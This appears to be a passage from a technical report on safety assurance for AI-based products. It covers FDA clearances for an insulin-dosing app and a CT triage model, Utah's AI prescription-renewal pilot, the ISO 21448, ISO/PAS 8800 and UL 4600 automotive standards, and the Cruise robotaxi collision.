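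The clearance covers much less. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a program that calculates insulin instructions from the clinician's settings, and never mentions a language model. It compares UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier insulin adviser with the same intended use. The company submitted software tests and studies of whether people could use the app safely, but no clinical study. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers that the language model turns conversation into structured data, which a conventional program then uses to apply the clinician's protocol. That may explain why MedTech Dive still reported, after the August discussion paper, that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way".

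UpDoc also has a PCCP, which lets its maker add languages, new insulin products, ways of entering data, and doses based on the carbohydrates in a meal. Every version must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which gives the same dose for the same inputs. The changes listed in the public summary do not include replacing the language model.

The dosing logic is therefore a fully human-understood design, because an engineer can state the rule, trace it to the clinician's settings and predict what a change will do. The language model that talks with the patient can still cause harm by recording a reading incorrectly. Suppose a clinician sets the program to raise the dose when the average of three morning readings exceeds 130. A patient reports 120, 125 and 80, which average 108, so the dose should stay the same. If the language model records 80 as 180, the average becomes 142, and the program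 dangerously raises the dose even though it applies its rule correctly. The maker's plan requires data from newly added sources to match manual entries exactly, which shows that the maker and the FDA take this kind of error seriously.

#### A scan reader that gains findings one submission at a time

The Tel Aviv company Aidoc has trained CARE, a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many uses), on medical images. In February 2025, Aidoc announced its first clearance for a product built on CARE, which covered only rib fractures. In January 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a version that flags 11 conditions on body scans, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and liver injuries. The software alerts specialists to urgent cases, but they must still read the full images. Its algorithm is a locked version of CARE, fine-tuned for this task. A separate FDA clearance covers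 four more conditions, including a collapsed lung.

Aidoc advertises the 11 conditions, together with three cleared earlier, as the first "comprehensive" AI triage product. The FDA cleared named findings for a single purpose, not the foundation model for general use, and Aidoc had to submit evidence for each addition.

Adding findings can also increase the number of false alarms from the product as a whole. Aidoc reports an average specificity of 98% for the 11 conditions, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*. If each test wrongly flagged 2% of healthy patients, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag on a healthy patient's scan would be 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. The errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but a radiologist may still get many more false alarms from 11 accurate detectors than from one.

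Both cases also show that products can have the same intended use if they do the same job for the user, even if they do it very differently. The FDA compared the 11-condition product with an Aidoc program that flagged only tears in the aorta, and accepted that they had the same intended use because both alert specialists to urgent scans. It also accepted that UpDoc had the same intended use as an adviser that may have had no language model.

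### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic began handling prescription renewal requests in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had granted it "regulatory mitigation", a temporary relaxation of state rules under agreed conditions. Deseret News (2026) describes a 12-month agreement for patients with chronic conditions. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that the system may evaluate a patient's answers and renew a prescription without a clinician taking part at the time.

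Doctronic designed the system, and people set its limits in the agreement. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company restricted it to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The system may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription.

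During the first phase, physicians review every recommendation. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that, in early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and left the other 28% for a physician to decide. In the state's five-month data, the reviewing physicians agreed with most of the recommendations to renew.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Most people who ask to renew a long-standing prescription probably should have it renewed. If physicians would approve 95% of the requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time. The important figure is how often the AI would have renewed a drug that a careful physician would have stopped. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may also miss some of those cases because of automation bias. A fairer test would have physicians decide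 without seeing the recommendation, then compare their decisions with the AI's.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. Without it, the AI and the reviewing physician may not learn of a new diagnosis or blood test result that makes a drug unsafe. The office compared this with ordinary practice, where professionals also renew prescriptions on incomplete information.

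Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians responsible for licensing felt "blindsided" by the trial. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still checking every recommendation. That answers the concern only for the first phase, since the trial is meant to reduce clinicians' work.

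Utah can relax only its own rules. Under the FDA's guidance, software that renews a prescription without a professional's review would not qualify for the decision-support exemption. Failing to qualify does not settle whether the software is a device, and the FDA's discussion paper leaves the boundary for agents unclear. For now, an agreement between a company and a state office sets the limits on an agent that acts on patients' care, while UpDoc's much more constrained calculator went through federal review.

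### Whether a fixed intended use can hold

The intended use held in both FDA clearances because the surrounding software tightly limits what the general model can do. A conventional program sets UpDoc's dose, regardless of the language model's output in conversation. Aidoc's software can raise only the flags its engineers built. For either company to add another task, people have to design it, test it, and either fit it within an authorised plan or submit it to the FDA.

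A general assistant has no such barrier. The maker of the FDA's hypothetical intensive-care alarm discovered the alarm's new ability, but users may be the first to find a new ability in a language model. A hospital might buy an assistant to summarise records, and its doctors might soon ask it for diagnoses. The product would then be doing a different job, even though the maker had not changed it or its label. The FDA's discussion paper notes that a conversation can drift from giving information to directing treatment, and proposes that makers test whether the software stays within its scope.

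Such tests can only limit the problem. By the 3/*p* rule for failure-free testing, 3,000 test conversations with no lapse would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in a thousand goes out of scope. A service with 100,000 conversations a day could still have about 100 lapses daily, and users who deliberately push against the limits would cause more. Agents are even harder to test thoroughly. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of eight steps has 100 million possible sequences, even without counting variations in what it writes.

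Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on conversation. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any drug outside Doctronic's list of 191 or any renewal longer than 90 days, regardless of how the AI reached its decision. This is the kind of guard Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. But it cannot determine whether a particular patient should still be taking a permitted drug, which is the decision the agent was built to make.

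A fixed intended use can therefore constrain a general model if people translate it into technical limits on what the product can do. If it appears only on the label, it mainly restricts what the maker may claim. The technical limits also put the maker at a commercial disadvantage, because it must collect evidence and perhaps wait for a regulator before offering a new task that its model can already do. Competitors whose products qualify for the exemption, or who find a state willing to relax its rules, can move faster.

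## ISO 21448 and the safety of learned driving perception

A medical regulator can limit a product's intended use, but a car on a public road has to handle whatever situations arise there. Many cars now use neural networks to find pedestrians in camera images. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, does little to establish that such a network detects pedestrians well enough.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers work out how a malfunction could hurt someone, set safety goals, and guard against the broken hardware and design errors that could violate them. But a network can classify a pedestrian as part of a hedge without any malfunction, even when the camera takes a sharp picture and the computer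 runs the network exactly as its developers intended. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a function is safe if it works as intended, so a car can comply fully with the standard and still hit the pedestrian.

*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls functional safety "inward looking" because it concentrates on faulty components. Makers of automated cars also have to consider what the sensors can miss and how the car decides what to do. ISO accepts that the network's mistake can be seen as a design error, which ISO 26262 already tells engineers to avoid, but argues that such shortfalls need measures of their own. In the hedge example, no reviewer can find the faulty line of code because none exists, so engineers have to discover the conditions in which the network makes this mistake.

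ISO wrote a second standard for this purpose, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually call SOTIF. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the 2019 version covered driver assistance up to Level 2, where the car steers and brakes but the driver must keep watching. The 2022 edition covers all levels up to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere, and adds monitoring after sale. It excludes functions that engineers already know how to test, such as airbags.

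### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. In one of ISO's examples, an incomplete specification of following distance lets a car drive too close to the car in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range.

An insufficiency does harm only when it is activated by what ISO calls a triggering condition. For example, an emergency braking system on a motorway might mistake a road sign for a car and brake hard. Its tendency to confuse the two is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists glare, weather and unusual road users among the possible triggers.

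Drivers can also contribute to harm. ISO describes a Level 2 car with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The car causes harm only if the driver is distracted while one condition makes the car steer wrongly and another stops the camera from detecting the distraction. Engineers therefore have to analyse foreseeable misuse as well as sensors.

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples in the table are for an automated taxi.

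| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses at midday and the taxi brakes in time | Area 2: tests show that the taxi brakes late when the sun is low |
| Unknown | Area 4: the taxi would brake for a person in a dragon costume, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the taxi would miss a person carrying a large mirror, but nobody has thought of it |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes engineers moving unknown hazards into Area 2 by identifying them, and then into Area 1 by mitigating them. A careful search therefore makes the list of known hazards longer at first, so a company's short list may reflect either a safe car or a superficial search.

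### A pedestrian detector in low sun

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) takes a learned emergency braking system for pedestrians through the SOTIF process. The same steps apply to the hypothetical taxi, a driverless vehicle that travels at up to 50 km/h. The taxi finds pedestrians with only a forward camera and a neural network, which keeps the example simple.

The engineers begin by specifying the function and its operational design domain (ODD). The taxi takes half a second to detect a person and apply the brakes, then slows by 8 metres per second every second. From 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it needs this much room to stop:

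13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 6.9 + 12.1 = 19 metres

They specify that the network must detect pedestrians at 30 metres, which leaves a reasonable margin.

Next they identify hazards. The taxi could fail to brake for a person, or brake for nothing and be hit from behind. For each hazard they assess the risk and set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will tolerate. ISO suggests that makers might use traffic statistics to set this as a maximum number of accidents over a given distance.

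The engineers then look for triggering conditions. They suspect glare, so they test the taxi with the sun just above the horizon and directly behind a pedestrian. The network detects the person at only 12 metres. The taxi travels 6.9 of those metres before it starts to brake, and hits the person at about 38 km/h. The shorter detection range is a performance insufficiency. The specification was also insufficient, because it allowed the taxi to drive at full speed in any daylight.

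This response is unacceptable, so the engineers must change the function or restrict its use. They could add a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, or retrain the network on more pictures taken in low sun. They could also program the taxi to slow to 35 km/h in strong glare, since it can stop from that speed in about 11 metres. In a car with a driver, the system could hand over control, but the taxi would have to stop somewhere safe. After any change, the engineers update the specification and repeat the analysis, because a fix can introduce new insufficiencies. For example, the lower speed limit helps only if the taxi can detect glare reliably.

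After that, the engineers verify the taxi's behaviour in the known scenarios. They test the camera, the planning software and the brakes separately, then drive the whole taxi towards dummies at different sun angles. To validate it against unknown scenarios, they drive for long periods in varied conditions and run simulations, looking for hazards that nobody had listed. If either stage reveals too much risk, they modify the function again. Otherwise, the company evaluates all the evidence and decides whether to recommend release.

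#### Monitoring after release

The final step is to watch for problems in the field, such as the crashes that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in October 2024. The cars were using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which drivers must supervise. They crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of them killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) began a more detailed stage of its investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. It describes the problem as a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system", which should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. That system is the same sort of safeguard as the taxi's glare detector. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) quotes the agency's plan to examine an updated version of the system and six more incidents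 that may be related.

A safeguard that uses the same camera as the network it protects may fail when the network does, much as separately written programs often fail together. If the same glare always caused both the taxi's network and its glare detector to fail, the detector would add no protection.

Investigators may also want to know whether a company already knew about the hazard. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, NHTSA has asked Tesla for material related to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two models. The document might help show whether low-visibility failures were a known hazard (Area 2) or an unknown one (Area 3) at the time.

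### How many miles would be enough

The most direct way to cover unknown scenarios is to drive until the accident rate is clear. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far that would be. People in the United States drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on its roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure calculation used for aircraft software, showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take:

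3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Kalra and Paddock treat this as a minimum, since even good cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the hundred cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving. Less serious outcomes are more common, so testing for them takes much less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-failure distance is about 4 million miles.

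In 2016, these distances seemed out of reach because Google's test cars had covered only 1.3 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026. That is very close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but it does not complete their test, which requires a run with no deaths and assumes that the system stays the same throughout. The national death rate also includes rural roads and motorways, which may differ greatly from the places where Waymo operates.

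Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Over more than 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) counted 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury. This is the company's own analysis, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study with a similar conclusion. In that study, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars therefore had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance. This is strong evidence for fewer crashes and injuries, but the evidence on deaths alone is weaker because only about three would be expected over 271 million miles at the average human rate.

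Waymo collected most of this evidence by operating on public roads, so it could not have used that evidence to decide whether to start. A company preparing its first release needs another way to make that decision.

### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful. In scenario-based testing, engineers skip the uneventful miles and test the situations that might cause harm, in simulation or on a test track. They can then combine the results:

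*R* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *u*

Here *R* is the rate of harm per mile, each *f* is how often a scenario occurs per mile, each *p* is the chance of harm when it does, and *u* is the harm from scenarios not on the list.

Suppose the taxi meets a pedestrian crossing the road in low sun once every 10,000 miles. The engineers want this scenario to cause no more than one collision per 100 million miles, so the taxi must fail in at most one such encounter in 10,000. To show that it does, they need about 30,000 encounters without a collision, by the zero-failure calculation. Meeting that many on the road would take 300 million miles of driving, but a simulator can run the encounters alone.

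The saving depends on several assumptions. If pedestrians really cross in low sun once every 1,000 miles, the risk is ten times the calculated figure. The 30,000 tests must also vary as real encounters do, in clothing, speed, road surface and dirt on the lens. Otherwise, the engineers are largely repeating one test. Glare is particularly hard to simulate because it depends on how light scatters inside the lens and how the sensor responds when part of the picture is too bright. If the simulated glare is too mild, the taxi may pass every test and still fail in real low sun.

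*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* notes that the 2019 version of the standard gave examples of what to consider when testing perception but left open how to carry out the tests. A draft of the current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), includes annexes on sampling scenarios and reducing the amount of validation testing. However good these methods are, they apply only to scenarios that someone has described, and the last term, *u*, covers the rest.

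### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 applies to perception and decision-making whether or not a car uses machine learning, so it has relatively little detail about trained models. ISO addressed them in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full standard. The specification adapts both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components and covers some functions outside SOTIF, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

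ISO's main addition is a life cycle for datasets, in which developers analyse how flaws in the data could cause harm, set requirements, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain the dataset. For the taxi, they might realise that the people labelling pictures cannot see pedestrians in strong glare. The labellers would leave those pedestrians unmarked, and the network would learn to treat them as background. Collecting more pictures would not help if the labellers repeated the mistake. The developers could instead use a lidar to record where the pedestrians were. EASA's learning assurance has similar steps for managing data, but ISO connects them more explicitly to the ways bad data could injure someone.

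ISO also provides a life cycle for the whole AI system. Developers derive the trained model's safety requirements from the vehicle's, choose an architecture, test the model, and analyse its remaining errors. After release, they collect data from the field and assess new risks. If they retrain the model, they validate and approve it again before installing it in cars. ISO cannot approve vehicles, so whether a regulator takes part depends on national law.

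ISO requires each company to build its own argument that its AI components are safe enough, a form of safety case, rather than prescribing detailed requirements for the process or the product. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in cars, and is changing too quickly, for one set of requirements to fit. This lets companies adopt better methods as they appear, but two companies could follow the same document and produce evidence of very different quality.

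ISO also excludes some matters relevant to who designs the system. The document covers the principles of machine learning but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It has a chapter on confidence in development tools but gives no specific guidance for tools that use AI. If an AI agent selected the taxi's training pictures and wrote its training program, the developers would have only general principles for deciding how much to rely on the agent's work.

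ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. ISO says the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is also due for revision.

### Understanding when a system fails

Under ISO 21448, if low sun cuts a self-driving taxi's detection range to 12 metres, its engineers need to know this, what the taxi will do as a result, and how often it is likely to happen, but they do not need to explain how the network's weights cause it to miss a pedestrian in a bright image. ISO also considers it essential that users understand a system's behaviour and limits, which for a driver means knowing when to take over.

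ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach. ISO's August 2024 draft lists features that people can interpret and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output. Both appear in an informative annex, which offers examples that developers may use but sets no requirements.

Knowing the conditions under which a detector fails is often enough to prevent an accident. An engineer who knows that glare blinds the detector can make the taxi slow down in glare without knowing anything about the detector's weights. Applying that knowledge to new cases is harder. If the detector fails because glare saturates the camera's sensor, headlights at night may cause the same problem. If it fails because the training set had few long shadows, street lamps behind a pedestrian may be a greater danger. Engineers can test both ideas, but they may not think of either without some account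 of why the detector fails.

AI tools could also take over much of this search. A program could vary the sun, the clothing and the road in millions of simulated encounters and report the conditions in which the taxi failed. People would still have to decide how much risk to accept, because ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which no simulation can determine. A company could therefore follow the standard with people setting the acceptance criteria and AI doing most of the engineering.

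### Whether anyone can bound the unknown

Testing cannot prove that a list of scenarios is complete, but engineers can estimate how quickly they are still finding new ones. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is *n*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of events so far and *n*₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Suppose the taxi company records 100,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, and 200 types have occurred only once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is then about 0.2%. With one unusual event every 100 miles, a taxi will meet a new type about every 50,000 miles.

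A company can use that estimate to see that it is releasing too early, but the estimate is less useful as proof of safety because it measures how often new events occur, not how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide events into types. The company can count only the events that its taxis record. If the network misses a pedestrian who then steps out of the way, the log may show an empty road. The company would need another sensor or a human reviewer to discover the miss, and those may also miss things.

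Road testing can put an upper limit on the total risk from unknown scenarios without identifying any of them, because the overall accident rate includes them all. This is an advantage of Kalra and Paddock's approach over a list of scenarios. The limit holds for one version of the system in conditions like those of the test. New kinds of scooter, different road markings or a move to a snowier city can add scenarios absent from the earlier miles. Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty to remain even with better methods.

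Retraining also weakens the limit. Waymo's published total rose by about 50 million miles between its June and September 2026 updates. At that pace, one unchanged version would take more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles. Companies usually want to update their software much sooner, and an AI agent that designed and tested new versions could shorten the interval further. Some of the evidence from the old version would still apply to a similar new one, but engineers cannot reliably estimate how much because they cannot compare the two networks' mechanisms.

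## UL 4600 and the safety case for driverless vehicles

Testing cannot cover everything a driverless car will meet, so its maker has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600 is a standard for that argument. The US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) developed it with Edge Case Research, a company specialising in the safety of autonomous systems. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the project to a UL event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. UL (2020) announced the first edition on 1 April 2020. The third edition added self-driving trucks in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). It appears to be the current edition.

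### Topics instead of tests

"We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, told Mobility Engineering. "We're standardizing the safety case." UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, and makers choose their own sensors and software. Many product standards, by contrast, specify what to build or which test to pass. A standard for brakes, for example, might set a maximum stopping distance.

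Much of UL 4600 consists of numbered clauses, each with a list of "prompt elements", which are topics the maker should address in its safety case. UL grades these elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and has a further class for pitfalls. The elements cover hazards as unusual as lightning striking a moving car, or a strip of black tyre tread lying on fresh black asphalt.

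A maker can leave a hazard out of its vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), but must argue that doing so is safe. UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle that is not meant to drive in snow. Snow may still start to fall during a trip, so the maker has to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane. The maker also needs evidence that surprise snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for the occasional stopped vehicle to be an acceptable risk. UL warns that its lists are incomplete and that meeting its requirements may not be sufficient.

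The maker also decides what "acceptable" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL defines a safe vehicle as one whose remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", which gives whoever writes the case a lot of latitude. UL treats how much risk society should accept as a legal and ethical question outside the standard. In principle, two companies could both conform even if one aimed for a death rate ten times the other's.

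UL 4600 has clauses on sensing, perception and machine learning. For learned components, UL expects makers to consider how inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training data, could affect safety. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, the version UL put to a vote before publication required a maker claiming that its perception system worked acceptably to report at least how often the system missed objects and how often it detected objects that were not there. The maker chose how to justify those rates.

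### A small safety case

The hypothetical taxi used to illustrate ISO 21448 finds pedestrians with one camera and a neural network, and slows down in glare. Suppose its maker wants to claim that the taxi's risk of hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low throughout its ODD. This top claim is too broad to test directly, so the maker divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a fact that would undermine a claim.

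| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has identified the ways the taxi could hit a pedestrian | Hazard analysis, expert review, UL's prompt elements | A situation that nobody considered |
| The network detects pedestrians at 30 metres in normal light | Results on pictures kept out of training | The pictures show few people in winter coats |
| In strong glare, the taxi slows to a speed from which it can stop in time | Track tests at different sun angles | The same glare blinds the glare detector |
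| From 50 km/h, the taxi stops within 19 metres | Brake tests | Wet leaves on the road |
| The maker will notice if any of these claims becomes false | Data from taxis in service | The taxis log only the pedestrians they detect |

The top claim could be false even if all the evidence is sound. For instance, the tests might not cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead. A reviewer therefore has to check whether each smaller claim is true and whether together they establish the top claim.

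### How AMLAS argues for the learned part

The claim about the network needs its own argument. Researchers at the University of York published a method for building such an argument in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS has six stages, each with a template that developers fill in with claims and evidence about their own system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a network that detects stop signs.

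In the first stage, scoping, engineers decide what the network must do for the car to be safe. They might start from how many stop signs a careful driver misses per 1,000 miles, then consider how many frames the camera records of each sign and how much distance the car needs to stop. In the example, the network must detect a stop sign in the right place in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the network's estimate of a sign's position must be accurate to within 1.2 metres.

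The second stage turns these three requirements into ones that machine learning engineers can test. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well it locates them. The score must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. A network could reach 0.90 by finding nearly every sign but placing some of them badly, so the developers have to show that any network that passes also meets the three original requirements.

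In the third stage, developers check that their data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example's pictures come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also finds too few pictures of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. In the fourth stage, the team trains many candidate networks, chooses one that balances missed signs and false detections well, and logs the reasons for its choices.

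In the fifth stage, verification, testers run the network on data that the developers have not used, including deliberately difficult pictures. They might add artificial fog until the score falls below 0.90, then compare that amount with the fog the car is likely to meet. In the last stage, deployment, the team repeats the tests on the car's own computer and plans how to monitor the network in service.

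#### A complete public example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. Although SMIRK has only one camera network and a very restricted ODD, its safety case needed 34 documents, datasets and other items. The researchers published all of it, including 185 gigabytes of labelled images, and warned that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car.

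SMIRK's requirements show why a single error rate is not enough. The network may miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of cases. In 99% of sequences of five frames, it must also not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. Suppose a network misses 7% of frames, and each miss is independent. The chance that it misses at least two frames out of five is:

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 4.2%

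That is four times the permitted 1%. To meet the second requirement, the network could miss only about 3.3% of frames. In practice it may need an even lower miss rate, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame often hides them in the next.

The SMIRK team also judged that a driver could usually compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking. That part of the argument would fail in a driverless taxi, even with the same network. This is why AMLAS begins with the vehicle and its surroundings instead of the network.

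Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to set precise safety requirements for a learned model, justify the choice of data, or check that the evidence stays valid once the system is in service. AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for systems that learn by trial and error.

### Measures that reveal a false claim

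A safety case can become wrong after the car goes on sale. The usual definition refers to safety "in a given operating environment", but roads change and vehicles meet unexpected obstacles. Koopman (2025) asks in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* whether that definition is broken.

UL addresses this problem with the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement that has a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the maker has to find out why. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes SPIs from other measures of performance. For example, a smooth ride matters to passengers, but a measure of smoothness is an SPI only if a claim about safety depends on it.

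Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure things that might cause harm later, such as how often one sensor misses a pedestrian that the others detect. UL does not let makers rely on lagging indicators alone. Makers must consider whether the indicators need to change when they update the software.

A single accident does not necessarily disprove a claim in the safety case. Suppose the claim is that a certain type of collision happens at most once per 100 million kilometres, and one happens by the time the fleet has driven 20 million. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one collision within that distance is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, so the claim may still be true. The chance of two or more is only 1.8%, so a second collision within the same distance would be a strong reason to doubt the claim.

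The opposite mistake, in which a claim is false but its indicator shows no violation, is more dangerous. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a set of indicators might fail, such as missing part of the safety case or warning too late for anyone to act. It proposes "meta-SPIs" to monitor the indicators themselves. One would detect a serious loss that occurred without any violation of a lower-level indicator. That would reveal a gap in the warnings, but perhaps only after someone had been hurt.

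Indicators also have to stay connected to the argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) proposes explicit links between a safety case's fixed arguments and its changing measurements. Without them, a company could collect a lot of data and not realise that one of its claims had become false.

### Who checks the case, and what outsiders can see

To conform to UL 4600, a company audits itself and then has an independent assessor review the safety case. The assessor can be one of the company's own employees, although Koopman recommends an outside organisation. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". UL does not award a special certificate, and the company need not announce that it conforms.

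This makes it hard to say how widely companies use the standard. Uber's self-driving unit published a safety case framework in 2019, and its head of safety joined the panel that approved UL 4600. The panel's 31 members also included people from Aurora, Argo AI, Nissan, the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 as a "suggested standard" that does not prescribe a design process, but that description is not a claim that Waymo conforms to it.

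Anyone can read the standard online for free, but outsiders usually cannot check a company's argument against it unless the company publishes the argument. They can see crash reports and the company's own statistics, but these would not show which hazards the company considered or dismissed, or whether the assessor objected.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

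The woman was crossing against the signal. The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would leave the lane before the taxi arrived. She did, but a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. To avoid her, the taxi would have had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. It sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

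The taxi stopped, but its software had wrongly identified the impact as a side collision, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off again with the woman underneath, although a camera showed her legs throughout. It stopped for good only when the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

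Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without investigating. It found no hardware or software fault, so in ISO 21448's terms the dragging was a functional insufficiency.

#### What a safety case could have caught

Quinn Emanuel and Exponent did not examine Cruise's safety engineering, so their reports do not establish what its safety case covered. But a good safety case should have included a claim that the taxi would not move after a collision if someone might be underneath. To support that claim, engineers would have needed to show that the taxi could locate a person beneath it, or that it would wait for help if it could not. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, and they might have prevented the dragging if it had waited.

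Cruise also had reasons to make the taxi pull over. Its cars had attracted criticism for blocking traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design. A safety case could have forced someone to openly weigh the risk of blocking the road against the risk of moving, though it would not have removed the conflict between them.

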